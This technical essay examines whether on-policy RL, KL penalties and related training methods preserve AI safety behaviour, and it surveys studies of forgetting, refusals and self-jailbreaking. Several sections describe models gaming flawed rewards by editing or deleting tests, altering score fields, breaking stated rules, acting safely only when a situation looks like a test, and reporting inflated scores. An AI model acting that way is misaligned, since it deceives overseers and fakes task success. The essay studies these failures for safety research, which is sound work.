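Developers may keep using on-policy sampling because a model that trains on its own samples can learn a new task without losing its old abilities, so developers who gave up on-policy training would lose capability. If the same mechanism protects safe habits, the safety benefit is structurally tied to capability and should last for as long as developers want capable models, even if nobody measures the benefit.

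### Learning without forgetting

When a network learns a new task, it often gets worse at earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting two training methods cause. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, and the other was RL with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can in simulation. With each method, they trained many copies per task, using different settings. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Scores on these tests hardly changed as RL improved the new skill, but they fell under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply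 when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses elsewhere.

RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain why it forgets less. It trains on the current model's own replies, and it makes wrong replies less likely. To test which one matters, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry task with an on-policy method that only reinforces right answers and an offline method that also pushes down wrong ones. The on-policy method forgot as little as GRPO, while the offline method behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the protection comes from training on the model's own samples.

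They also looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence of the trained model from the original, D(π₀‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounts for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. That figure comes from a toy problem in which a small network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones while the researchers tracked how well it still recognised items of clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still strong.

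The theory behind the paper's title is that on-policy RL ends at the successful policy nearest to its starting point. Suppose the reward is right-or-wrong, and let S be the set of right replies. Among the policies that always succeed, the one with the smallest divergence from the starting policy π₀ keeps the right replies in their original proportions and drops the rest:

$$\pi^\dagger(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)} \;\text{ for } y \in S, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln \pi_0(S \mid x).$$

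Among the policies that maximise reward, a vanishingly small KL penalty would select the one closest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients reach that same policy without a penalty, so training would still favour an ordinary solution over an equally good bizarre one.

The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted replies almost exactly, but a real update takes one small step towards them. With small steps, the more common of two right replies gains faster, because a reply's score rises in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a model gives one right reply a probability of 45 percent, another right reply 5 percent and a wrong reply 50 percent. The theorem predicts final odds of 9 to 1 between the right replies. Plain gradient ascent on the three scores reaches 81 to 1 by the time the wrong reply has fallen to 1 percent.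 In this simple case, RL favours right replies that were already common more strongly than the theorem predicts.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) found the same contrast in two families of models with up to eight billion parameters. Each model was trained on one task, then measured for its gain on that task and its average drop on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives both in percentage points for the larger model of each family. A negative drop is an improvement.

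| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
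| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These runs used a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models that trained on following instructions.

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons is hard to explain with the theory. They had the original model write answers, kept the correct ones and trained the model to imitate them. By the formula above, such answers follow the nearest successful policy, so imitating them should do little damage. Yet training a one-billion-parameter Llama model this way on general knowledge lowered its other scores by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. In tests on the Qwen models, forgetting became mild or disappeared when the current model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data. So the protection seems to depend on sampling repeatedly as the model changes. KL was also a weaker predictor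 of forgetting in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52, which for a linear fit means an R² of about 0.27.

On-policy training can also help when the rules of a task change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate streets using compass directions, then tested it with commands such as "left" and "right". Accuracy under the new rule rose from 80.8 to 91.8 percent with RL and fell to 1.3 percent with supervised fine-tuning.

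RLVR also leaves most of a model's next-token predictions nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training, token by token. The next-token probabilities stayed nearly the same at more than 83 percent of positions after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at over 98 percent with a more conservative recipe. Even where the probabilities had clearly shifted, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original model's top three. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

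### Why limits on update size persist

Developers limit the size of updates because the model that writes the replies is rarely quite the same as the model that learns from them. In mathematics experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), writing a batch of replies took 7.4 seconds and the update took 0.06 seconds. When writing takes so much longer than updating, developers often reuse a batch for several updates, or let some machines keep writing replies while others train. Part of the training data then comes from an older version of the model.

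Small differences between the two policies multiply over a long reply. If the new policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1 percent higher than the old one did, the whole reply becomes about 21,000 times more likely. An update that corrected for the difference by weighting each whole reply by this ratio would depend almost entirely on a few replies.

PPO and GRPO avoid this by clipping the ratio for each token, but a ratio is a crude measure of change. Raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent gives a ratio of 2, far outside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, even though the probability has changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Lowering one from 99 to 80 percent is a change of 19 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the band. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), a 2026 method, estimates how far apart the two next-token distributions are. It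 leaves a token out of the update if the distance is already too large and the update would increase it. The token filter that steadied training in TMax works on the same principle.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that a KL penalty can also stabilise training when generation and updates are out of sync. More developers are separating generation from updates to speed up training, which gives them more reason to keep a KL penalty or a similar limit.

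### A restraint that raises accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues were looking for a way to prevent reward hacking without holding the model near its starting point. Their idea is that an exploit often depends on details. A judge model might give full marks to a wrong answer, but only if the answer uses a particular odd format, so a slight change in the policy loses the reward. To steer training away from such sharp peaks, they subtract the squared size of the gradient from the objective:

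$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

Here J is the average reward from the judge, reward model or checker, and γ sets the strength of the restraint, called gradient regularisation. If small changes to a reply rarely change its true quality by much, a steep peak in the measured reward must be partly an error. (The proof covers policies with continuous actions, so for language models the support comes from experiments.)

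Two small models were trained on school mathematics. In one version a program checked the answers, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model scored them after being shown the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Training | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
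| RL, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| RL, KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| RL, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Models trained without constraints learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy in all four columns, so even developers who care only about scores have a reason to adopt it.

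### Three tests

All these results link something resembling safety to something developers want. Before relying on such a link, one should ask three questions about it:

1. **Removal.** Does capability fall when developers remove the method?
2. **Substitution.** Can another method keep the capability while losing the safety property?
3. **Relevance.** Is the quantity that capability depends on also the one that safety depends on?

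The first two follow from the definition of a structural tie. The relevance test is needed because the experiments measure forgetting, divergence or stability, but people use them to draw conclusions about safety.

### What removal costs

On-policy training does well on the removal test, with one exception. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following by about seven points more than GRPO did, for both models. A company that wanted only this skill and tested nothing else would pick fine-tuning and never see the damage to the model's old abilities. Developers of general assistants also test those abilities, so dropping on-policy training lowers their benchmark results. The tie between the benefit and capability therefore depends on what the benchmarks cover.

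Limits on update size, such as clipping, keep training stable when the training data is stale. If the model makes only one update on each fresh batch, the ratio between new and old probabilities is exactly 1 and clipping does nothing. Chen and colleagues trained their GRPO models this way, and the models still forgot very little, so clipping did not preserve their old abilities.

Removing gradient regularisation lowered the scores in the table above by 3 to 66 points. The models were tiny by current standards and the judge was weak. Nobody has shown that the gain persists with larger models and better judges.

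A removal test can also mislead if the method never worked. Shah and colleagues show that one way of adding the KL penalty to the loss produces a gradient that averages zero. Even with a positive β, this penalty does not pull the policy towards the reference model on average. Removing it would appear to show that the KL penalty has no benefit, but the result would only reflect a mistake in the code.

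### Substitutes that keep only what developers measure

Several methods can replace RL without giving up its resistance to forgetting. In a toy problem studied by Shenfeld and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning forgot less than RL when its labels came from the successful distribution closest to the starting model. It did about as well as RL when its labels came from an RL-trained model. These substitutes pose little threat to safety because they also keep the model close to its starting point.

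Replay is more worrying. It means mixing examples of old tasks into the new training data, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, calculate its effect in a simple model. Suppose a policy shows old behaviour with probability β (here a share of behaviour, unrelated to the KL penalty) and new behaviour otherwise, and the two never overlap. Supervised training on new examples alone then minimises

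$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_\beta) = \ln \frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{a term that does not depend on } \beta.$$

The training loss is smallest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour completely, however well the model had learned it. If a share λ of the examples show the old behaviour, the loss is smallest at β = λ instead.

The policy therefore keeps what the replay data contains. A developer who notices a drop in coding will add coding examples, and the score will recover. Nobody will add examples of an agent asking before it deletes files if no test showed that the habit had weakened. In the simple model, the habit's share then goes to zero while every benchmark score looks normal. Real networks lose habits less completely, because different behaviours share parameters and training stops early. But replay lets developers protect capabilities one at a time, so they no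 longer need a method that protects everything. GLM-5's final distillation stage already does something similar.

Limits on update size have many substitutes, including fresher samples, more precise arithmetic, a lower learning rate and choosing an early checkpoint. Any of these can keep a run from collapsing without limiting how far the model moves in total.

Gradient regularisation is a substitute for the KL penalty. It gives higher accuracy and prevents some reward hacking, but it doesn't hold the model near the reference model, so a developer who switches to it loses the KL penalty's preference for familiar behaviour. A company that can afford a stronger judge also has less reason to regularise, because Ackermann and colleagues found that a weaker judge with regularisation could match a stronger judge without it.

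### Whether capability and safety need the same thing

The nearest successful policy may still be unsafe. In the earlier example, only 70 percent of the model's successes were safe, so training that ends at this policy lowers the safe share from 90 to 70 percent. On-policy RL preserves the mix of safe and unsafe methods among the model's successes. If small steps favour the most common success, as in the example with three replies, then an exploit that is already the usual way to succeed will become even more common.

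The nearest successful policy can also be far from the original model on tasks that the original model can hardly do, which are often the tasks developers most want to train. If the only rewarded reply initially has a probability of one in a million, the distance is 13.8 nats.

Theories of forgetting can also assume the protection that people hope to derive from them. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that RL-style training keeps old behaviour when the target distribution includes a share of it, for example because of a KL penalty. They also find that a method that concentrates on high rewards can abandon the old behaviour entirely if the KL anchor is too weak. Similarly, in simulations by Chen and colleagues, RL kept the old behaviour intact when the new target was near something the policy already did, but began to forget it as the researchers moved the target further away.

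The finding that RLVR changes few tokens is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Sparse but Critical* had the original model write solutions to competition problems, but inserted tokens from the DAPO-trained model where the two disagreed most. Replacing about 8 percent of the tokens raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 44 percent, matching the DAPO-trained model. Most of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a reader. If so few tokens can produce most of an improvement in mathematics, they can also produce a change from honest work to cheating. For example, changing only a file name may be enough to make a coding agent edit the test instead of repairing the program.

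Whether gradient regularisation discourages an exploit depends on how fragile the exploit is. The method favours policies whose reward is high and barely changes when the policy shifts slightly. It therefore discourages inventing formatting tags to confuse a judge, which is a fragile exploit. But deleting a failing test earns a high reward whatever the agent calls its variables and however it words its explanation, so it fits what the method favours. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may steer training towards such flat but wrong solutions, although they saw no case of it.

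### A thousand small steps

The gap between stability and safety is easiest to calculate for limits on update size. Training stays stable if each update is small, whereas predictable behaviour requires the total change to stay small. Suppose a policy's behaviour follows a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, with a fixed covariance Σ, and training moves only its mean μ. The KL divergence between two such policies is

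$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\,\delta^2, \qquad \delta^2 = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where δ is the distance between the means in units of the policy's own spread. A limit of 0.01 nats per update allows a step of length δ = √0.02, or about 0.14.

If 1,000 such steps all point the same way, the distances add up to 141, which is 10,000 nats. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel. The squares of the steps then add up instead, giving an expected δ² of 20, or 10 nats. In general, for n steps of ε nats with an average cosine c between pairs of steps, the total is

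$$D_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\,\big(n + n(n-1)\,c\big).$$

| Average cosine between steps | Total divergence after 1,000 steps of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | 10 nats |
| 0.01 | 110 nats |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 nats |
| 1 (all aligned) | 10,000 nats |

If the updates share even a very slight common direction, the total divergence is eleven times larger. Training on a reward creates such a direction, since each update favours the same kinds of reply. Even 10 nats is enough to turn an action that starts at one in 22,000 into a near certainty. Language models are not Gaussians, and their divergence on a given prompt can't grow without limit once one reply is almost certain. But a limit on each step does not bound the total before that point, and neither does DPPO or any other filter that compares the policy with its own recent past.

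### Exploration pulls the other way

On-policy training keeps a model close to its existing behaviour partly because the model rarely tries anything else. Capability researchers regard this lack of exploration as a defect. *EEPO* (2025) describes a loop in which a model samples its most likely method of solving a problem, is rewarded, and then samples that method even more often, until better methods no longer appear. In the small-step example, the same loop raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1.

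EEPO breaks the loop by steering the model away from answers it already favors. For each question, the model writes half of its answers as usual. If its choices have become too predictable, EEPO makes a temporary copy of the model and trains the copy to avoid the answers just written. The copy writes the other half, and the original model then learns from all of them. For a model with three billion parameters, this raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 21.0 with ordinary GRPO to 26.1. A higher sampling temperature, a bonus for randomness, more attempts per question and DAPO's looser upper limit on probability ratios each also beat ordinary GRPO, with averages between 21.5 and 23.9.

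Selection for capability can favour methods that weaken the safety benefit. Exploration methods, for example, search for rewarded behaviour that the model rarely produces, including exploits. Training would still count as roughly on-policy, so someone who checks only for that would miss the change.

A larger training budget has a similar effect even without a new method. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. When the training games showed the switch to the hammer in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 RL runs learned it. RL even cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. With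 four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch.

The number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the hammer and win, calculated from the original model, predicted success. About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance of learning the switch, 10 gave a 10% chance, and 80 gave a 90% chance. For comparison, the TMax runs had 500 updates with 8 tasks each, or 4,000 groups of 32 attempts. An exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts would appear in about 126 of those groups, and one that works once in 10,000 would appear in about 13. The thresholds come from puzzle models with at most 85 million parameters, and they shift with the learning rate and the optimiser, so they can't predict what a large coding agent will learn. The dependence on budget is more likely to carry over, because a run ten times as long gives an exploit that is ten times rarer about the same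 number of chances.

An action can also spread to situations where it never succeeded during training. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools for that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other rules to change tools after a failure. Similarly, a coding agent that finds weak tests in some tasks could learn to look for them in others, including tasks where it never cheated during training.

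## Measuring safety behaviour before and after capability training

On-policy training preserves old abilities well, but the experiments showing this mostly measured abilities, not safe behaviour. Finding out whether safe behaviour also lasts requires giving a model the same safety test before and after capability training. Two studies did this with harmful requests, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, RLVR on mathematics and code left refusals intact. In the other, models trained to reason about the same subjects complied with most harmful requests. A third study found that RL can teach models to exploit flaws in their tasks while their scores stay level or rise.

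### Refusals after RLVR

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared eight trained models from the Qwen2.5 family with the models they started from. Six were trained with RLVR and two with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Each model responded to 1,418 harmful prompts from five existing test sets, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. One automatic grader scored the harm in each response from 0 to 4, and another judged whether the response was harmful.

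Across the RLVR models, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points and the harm score hardly changed. Fine-tuning raised the share by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning without the usual loss of safety.

Their results for individual models are less reassuring. The table below combines the five test sets, weighted by number of prompts, and adds accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

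| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% | 64.6% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.0% | 63.6% → 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | 63.6% → 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | 77.2% → 76.2% |
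| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | 81.6% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 81.6% → 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 81.6% → 91.6% |

All of the average improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before any RLVR. The Instruct models had already learned to behave as assistants, so they had the most safety to lose, and all three got slightly worse. For the largest, the rise of 4 points is more than chance variation in the answers would normally produce. But there is only one training run per recipe, and a second might not show the same rise.

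The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven. RLVR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 accuracy by 0.6 points, while fine-tuning raised it by at least 10. On a harder competition with 30 problems, RLVR raised accuracy from 13.3 to 16.7 percent, or one more problem solved, while the fine-tuned models reached 53 and 60 percent. Training that teaches a model very little also has little opportunity to change its safety behaviour. RLVR produced large gains in mathematics in two rows of the table, but those runs started from models without assistant training, so the table doesn't show what happens when an assistant learns a lot through RLVR.

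### What the drift bound covers

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should hold. They group replies into recurring patterns of text, called paths, and assume that each path has a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe. If success and safety are statistically independent across the paths for a prompt, the covariance that drives the change is zero and average safety stays the same. If they aren't independent, the change still has a limit:

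$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^2] - 1.$$

Here s is a path's chance of being safe, and ρ is its probability after training divided by its probability before.

This limit is very loose. In the earlier example, where the reference model succeeds 20 percent of the time, the safe share fell by 5 points at β = 1, but the bound allows a fall of 51. As β shrinks, χ² approaches 1/p − 1, where p is the original success rate. With p = 0.2, χ² approaches 4 and the bound approaches 2, or 200 percentage points. No share can change by more than 100 points, so with a weak penalty the bound is informative only when the model already succeeds more than half the time.

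One can see where the slack comes from by writing the change exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \mathrm{corr}(s, \rho)\;\mathrm{SD}(s)\;\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The bound sets both the correlation and the standard deviation to 1. In the example they are −0.33 and 0.3, so the true fall is 20 points, while the bound gives 200. A developer who wants a useful limit therefore has to measure how safety varies with success, which makes the bound unnecessary.

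A larger problem is that the theorem covers only the prompts in the training set. Nearly every reply to an arithmetic problem is harmless, whether right or wrong, so safety and success are trivially independent there. The harmful requests in the five test sets never appear in training, so the objective contains no reward or penalty for them and every way of answering them scores the same. In a real run, training still changes those answers because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, an effect the theorem leaves out.

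Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward, one that is zero outside the target task, makes independence plausible. If training included the harmful prompts with a constant reward of zero and a KL penalty, the optimal policy would answer them exactly as the reference model does. But that result would come from the KL penalty on those prompts, which ordinary RLVR doesn't apply. For agents, the independence assumption can fail even on training prompts, since an attempt that edits the tests may succeed because it is unsafe.

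The theorem also doesn't cover runs without a KL penalty. The objective then rewards all successful replies equally, so a policy that produces only successful but unsafe replies gets full reward. Independence in the reference model cannot rule this out.

The experiments used almost no divergence penalty, with β set to 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the largest. Even a divergence of 100 nats would lower a smaller model's reward by only 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Such a weak penalty is unlikely to explain why the models kept refusing. On-policy sampling and short training are more likely causes, so the measurements are more relevant than the theory to training recipes without a penalty.

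### A broader replication

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with four assistant models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained each on mathematics and on programming, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by RLVR with GRPO. They tested 15 properties, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

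Most studies test whether safety changed significantly, and a small or noisy experiment can easily fail to detect a change. Elcock and colleagues also used an equivalence test, which counts a property as preserved only if the data rule out a change of 5 points or more. They compared 15 properties in each of 4 models, for a total of 60 comparisons.

| | Fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, ignoring direction | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
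| Equivalent to the starting model | 32 | 47 |
| Changed | 18 | 3 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

This is better evidence for the claim about RLVR, because every starting model was an assistant. All three changes under RLVR occurred in the largest Llama model, which got better at resisting attempts to bypass its refusals and endorsed stereotypes less often, but invented more facts about things that do not exist. The figures average the mathematics and programming runs, so opposite changes could partly cancel. A 5-point margin is also wide for a model that gives harmful answers only 5 percent of the time, since that rate could nearly double and stay within it.

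Fine-tuning caused 28 improvements and 30 declines in model properties. Early stopping would not have prevented much of this drift, because it was often substantial by the time the model had learned its task. One model's score for following formatting instructions had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 points by the end.

Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to fine-tuning for two of the models. The average change fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 4.26 at β = 0.05, 3.80 at 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5. The penalty reduced both harmful and beneficial changes. Even with the strongest penalty, fine-tuning preserved the starting behaviour less well than RLVR did, which suggests that on-policy sampling helps preserve behaviour in a way that the penalty alone does not. The experiment did not test RLVR without the penalty. Chen and colleagues' runs without the penalty are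 the closest available evidence, since their measure of forgetting included two safety tests.

### Compliance after reasoning training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports a much more worrying result from tests of nine publicly available reasoning models. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were built on Qwen, Llama and Phi models. Developers had trained them on mathematics, science or code, with no harmful material. Yong and Bach gave them the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, all of which a model should clearly refuse, and capped their reasoning at 500 tokens. A language model then rated each final answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5, with 2 as the threshold for harmful compliance.

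The starting models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the requests. After reasoning training, they complied with 60 to 95 percent. In a substantial share of these failures, the model's chain of thought contained text that argued against its own refusal, although the user had not tried to trick it. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They used GPT-5 to detect it and checked the results against 250 cases they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 was correct on 94 percent of the cases it flagged and found 93 percent of the true ones.

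The models could still recognise harmful requests. In over 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning before complying. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests, they labelled 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe. A safety test that checks only whether a model recognises harm would have missed the loss of safety behaviour.

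The researchers tested whether the reasoning text causes compliance or merely accompanies it by stopping a seven-billion-parameter model after such a sentence and having it write a different one in its place. They measured how far each version shifted the model's internal activity along a direction that separates complying from refusing. On average, the original sentences shifted the activity 3.1 units towards compliance, and the replacements shifted it 0.2 units towards refusal.

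The seven-billion-parameter model had learned from only 1,000 reasoning examples, and adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety was enough to prevent the loss. The resulting model refused over 95 percent of harmful requests, with no measured decline in mathematics or science. If refusing had itself lowered the scores, adding the safety examples should have lowered them too. The original decline in refusals therefore looks like a side effect of data that contained nothing about refusal, rather than a result of training that selected against it.

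### Exploits that task scores miss

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, but not how it behaves on an ordinary task with a flawed reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML 2026, studies this behaviour using four games in which models train by RL. Each game has a loophole that the model isn't told about. In one, the model can exploit the loophole by behaving safely only when the situation resembles a test. In the others, it can overstate its confidence in its answers, copy text to raise an automatic score, or alter a score field that it can write to.

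The models often found the loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary task performance held steady or improved. The exploits transferred to other tasks in structured but limited ways. They also spread to other models that learned from an exploiting model through fine-tuning. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had discovered it through RL than from one that had copied it.

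*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) provides separate evidence with a stricter definition of an exploit. In each task, an agent can do the work within the stated rules, but some way of breaking them earns more reward than any permitted solution. The environment records every action, so a program can verify both the violation and the extra reward without a judge model. Shen trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on these tasks with GRPO, and the instructions always included the rules.

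In one task the agent completes jobs by calling an outside service, and it may make only a limited number of calls. Training increased useful work, which Shen checked independently, but also sharply increased rule-breaking that raised the score. The score measured the work accurately but did not account for the limit. In another task the agent repairs software and publishes a report on the result. During training, the reported score approached its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. A developer could have caught the second problem with a better measure of the work, but no measure of the work alone would reveal the first.

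Training can teach a model to break rules even when rules and reward conflict in only a minority of tasks. When a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, 97.9 percent of attempts at the service task broke the rules in a way that increased reward after 128 updates. Training also produced violations in some tasks where the original model had shown none. This does not establish that the behaviour was new, because 36 attempts without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent, which is often enough for on-policy training to reinforce.

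### How the results fit together

The studies of refusal agree where they overlap. Both tested the fine-tuned model s1.1-32B and found a large loss of safety. Most of Yong and Bach's models were trained on reasoning traces, the same method that reduced safety in Cho and colleagues' experiment. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) grouped reasoning models by training method and also found the strongest and most consistent declines after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

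Two of Yong and Bach's nine models fit this explanation less well, because the paper classes them as trained only with RL. Nvidia built one of them, Nemotron, from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, so it may have lost its refusals before RL began. The other, UniReason, was trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems and still became far more compliant. Although UniReason is only one model, it rules out the claim that RLVR always preserves refusals.

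The measured effect of capability training on safety depends heavily on which earlier model counts as "before". *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same size and architecture. On questions involving deception, the reasoning model's safety score was 0.35 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's was 0.91. But according to DeepSeek's documentation, the reasoning model was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers 60 percent of the time in Cho and colleagues' tests. Much of the gap may therefore have existed before the reasoning training.

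The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about a single model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. On the AILuminate test, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 35.4 percent of harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 4.8 percent for the ordinary assistant, but it rose to 9.8 percent after DPO and RL. Post-training therefore made the assistant much safer than the pretrained model, even though the stages after fine-tuning roughly doubled its rate of unsafe answers.

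OLMo 3 also shows how much RL's effect on safety depends on the training data and reward. Its developers ran RL directly on the pretrained model with several kinds of task. On a second safety test, the pretrained model's unsafe rate was 39.0 percent. After RL, the rate was 10.3 percent for the version trained to follow instructions, 25.7 percent for code, 35.1 percent for mathematics and 55.7 percent for general tasks. These runs differ in several respects, so they don't isolate one cause, but they make it hard to defend any claim about what RL does to safety that doesn't mention the tasks.

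Some of the apparent effect of reasoning training may come from letting the finished model reason before it answers. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so Latif and colleagues compared the two modes using identical weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes they tested, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase was not statistically significant. When they also counted unsafe content in the reasoning itself, the increases were between 5.2 and 13.4 points. Comparing a model that answers directly with a successor that reasons first therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of reasoning before answering.

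Refusing harmful requests and resisting flawed rewards are also different properties, and no result here suggests that one guarantees the other. RLVR on mathematics with a reliable answer key gives a model little incentive to change how it treats harmful requests. RL on agent tasks with a loophole gives it a strong incentive to use the loophole, though it may keep refusing harmful requests throughout. Even at its strongest, Cho and colleagues' evidence therefore has little bearing on coding agents that learn from weak tests.

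### What a decisive study needs

To settle whether RLVR preserves safety, a study would need to compare models at the same level of capability. If fine-tuning adds 10 points in mathematics and RLVR adds 1, RLVR may look safer only because the model learned less. Researchers could save both models regularly during training and compare their safety when each has gained, say, 5 points, then again at 10. If one method never reaches 10, that is also worth reporting.

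Testing safety at regular checkpoints also reveals changes that a test of the final model alone would miss. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which trained models with a safety reward, one run's safety score dropped to 0.43 shortly after update 100. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best benchmark score could release a model from such a dip.

Removing the suspected component is the only direct test of what protects safety. For RLVR, the two main candidates are on-policy sampling and the KL penalty. Researchers could train on either the model's own fresh samples or a fixed set of answers, each with and without the penalty, while keeping the tasks and starting model the same. Elcock and colleagues varied the penalty only for fixed answers. The starting model should reliably refuse harmful requests, and at least some training tasks should contain a loophole, because training with a perfect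 answer key cannot show whether the component protects against flawed rewards.

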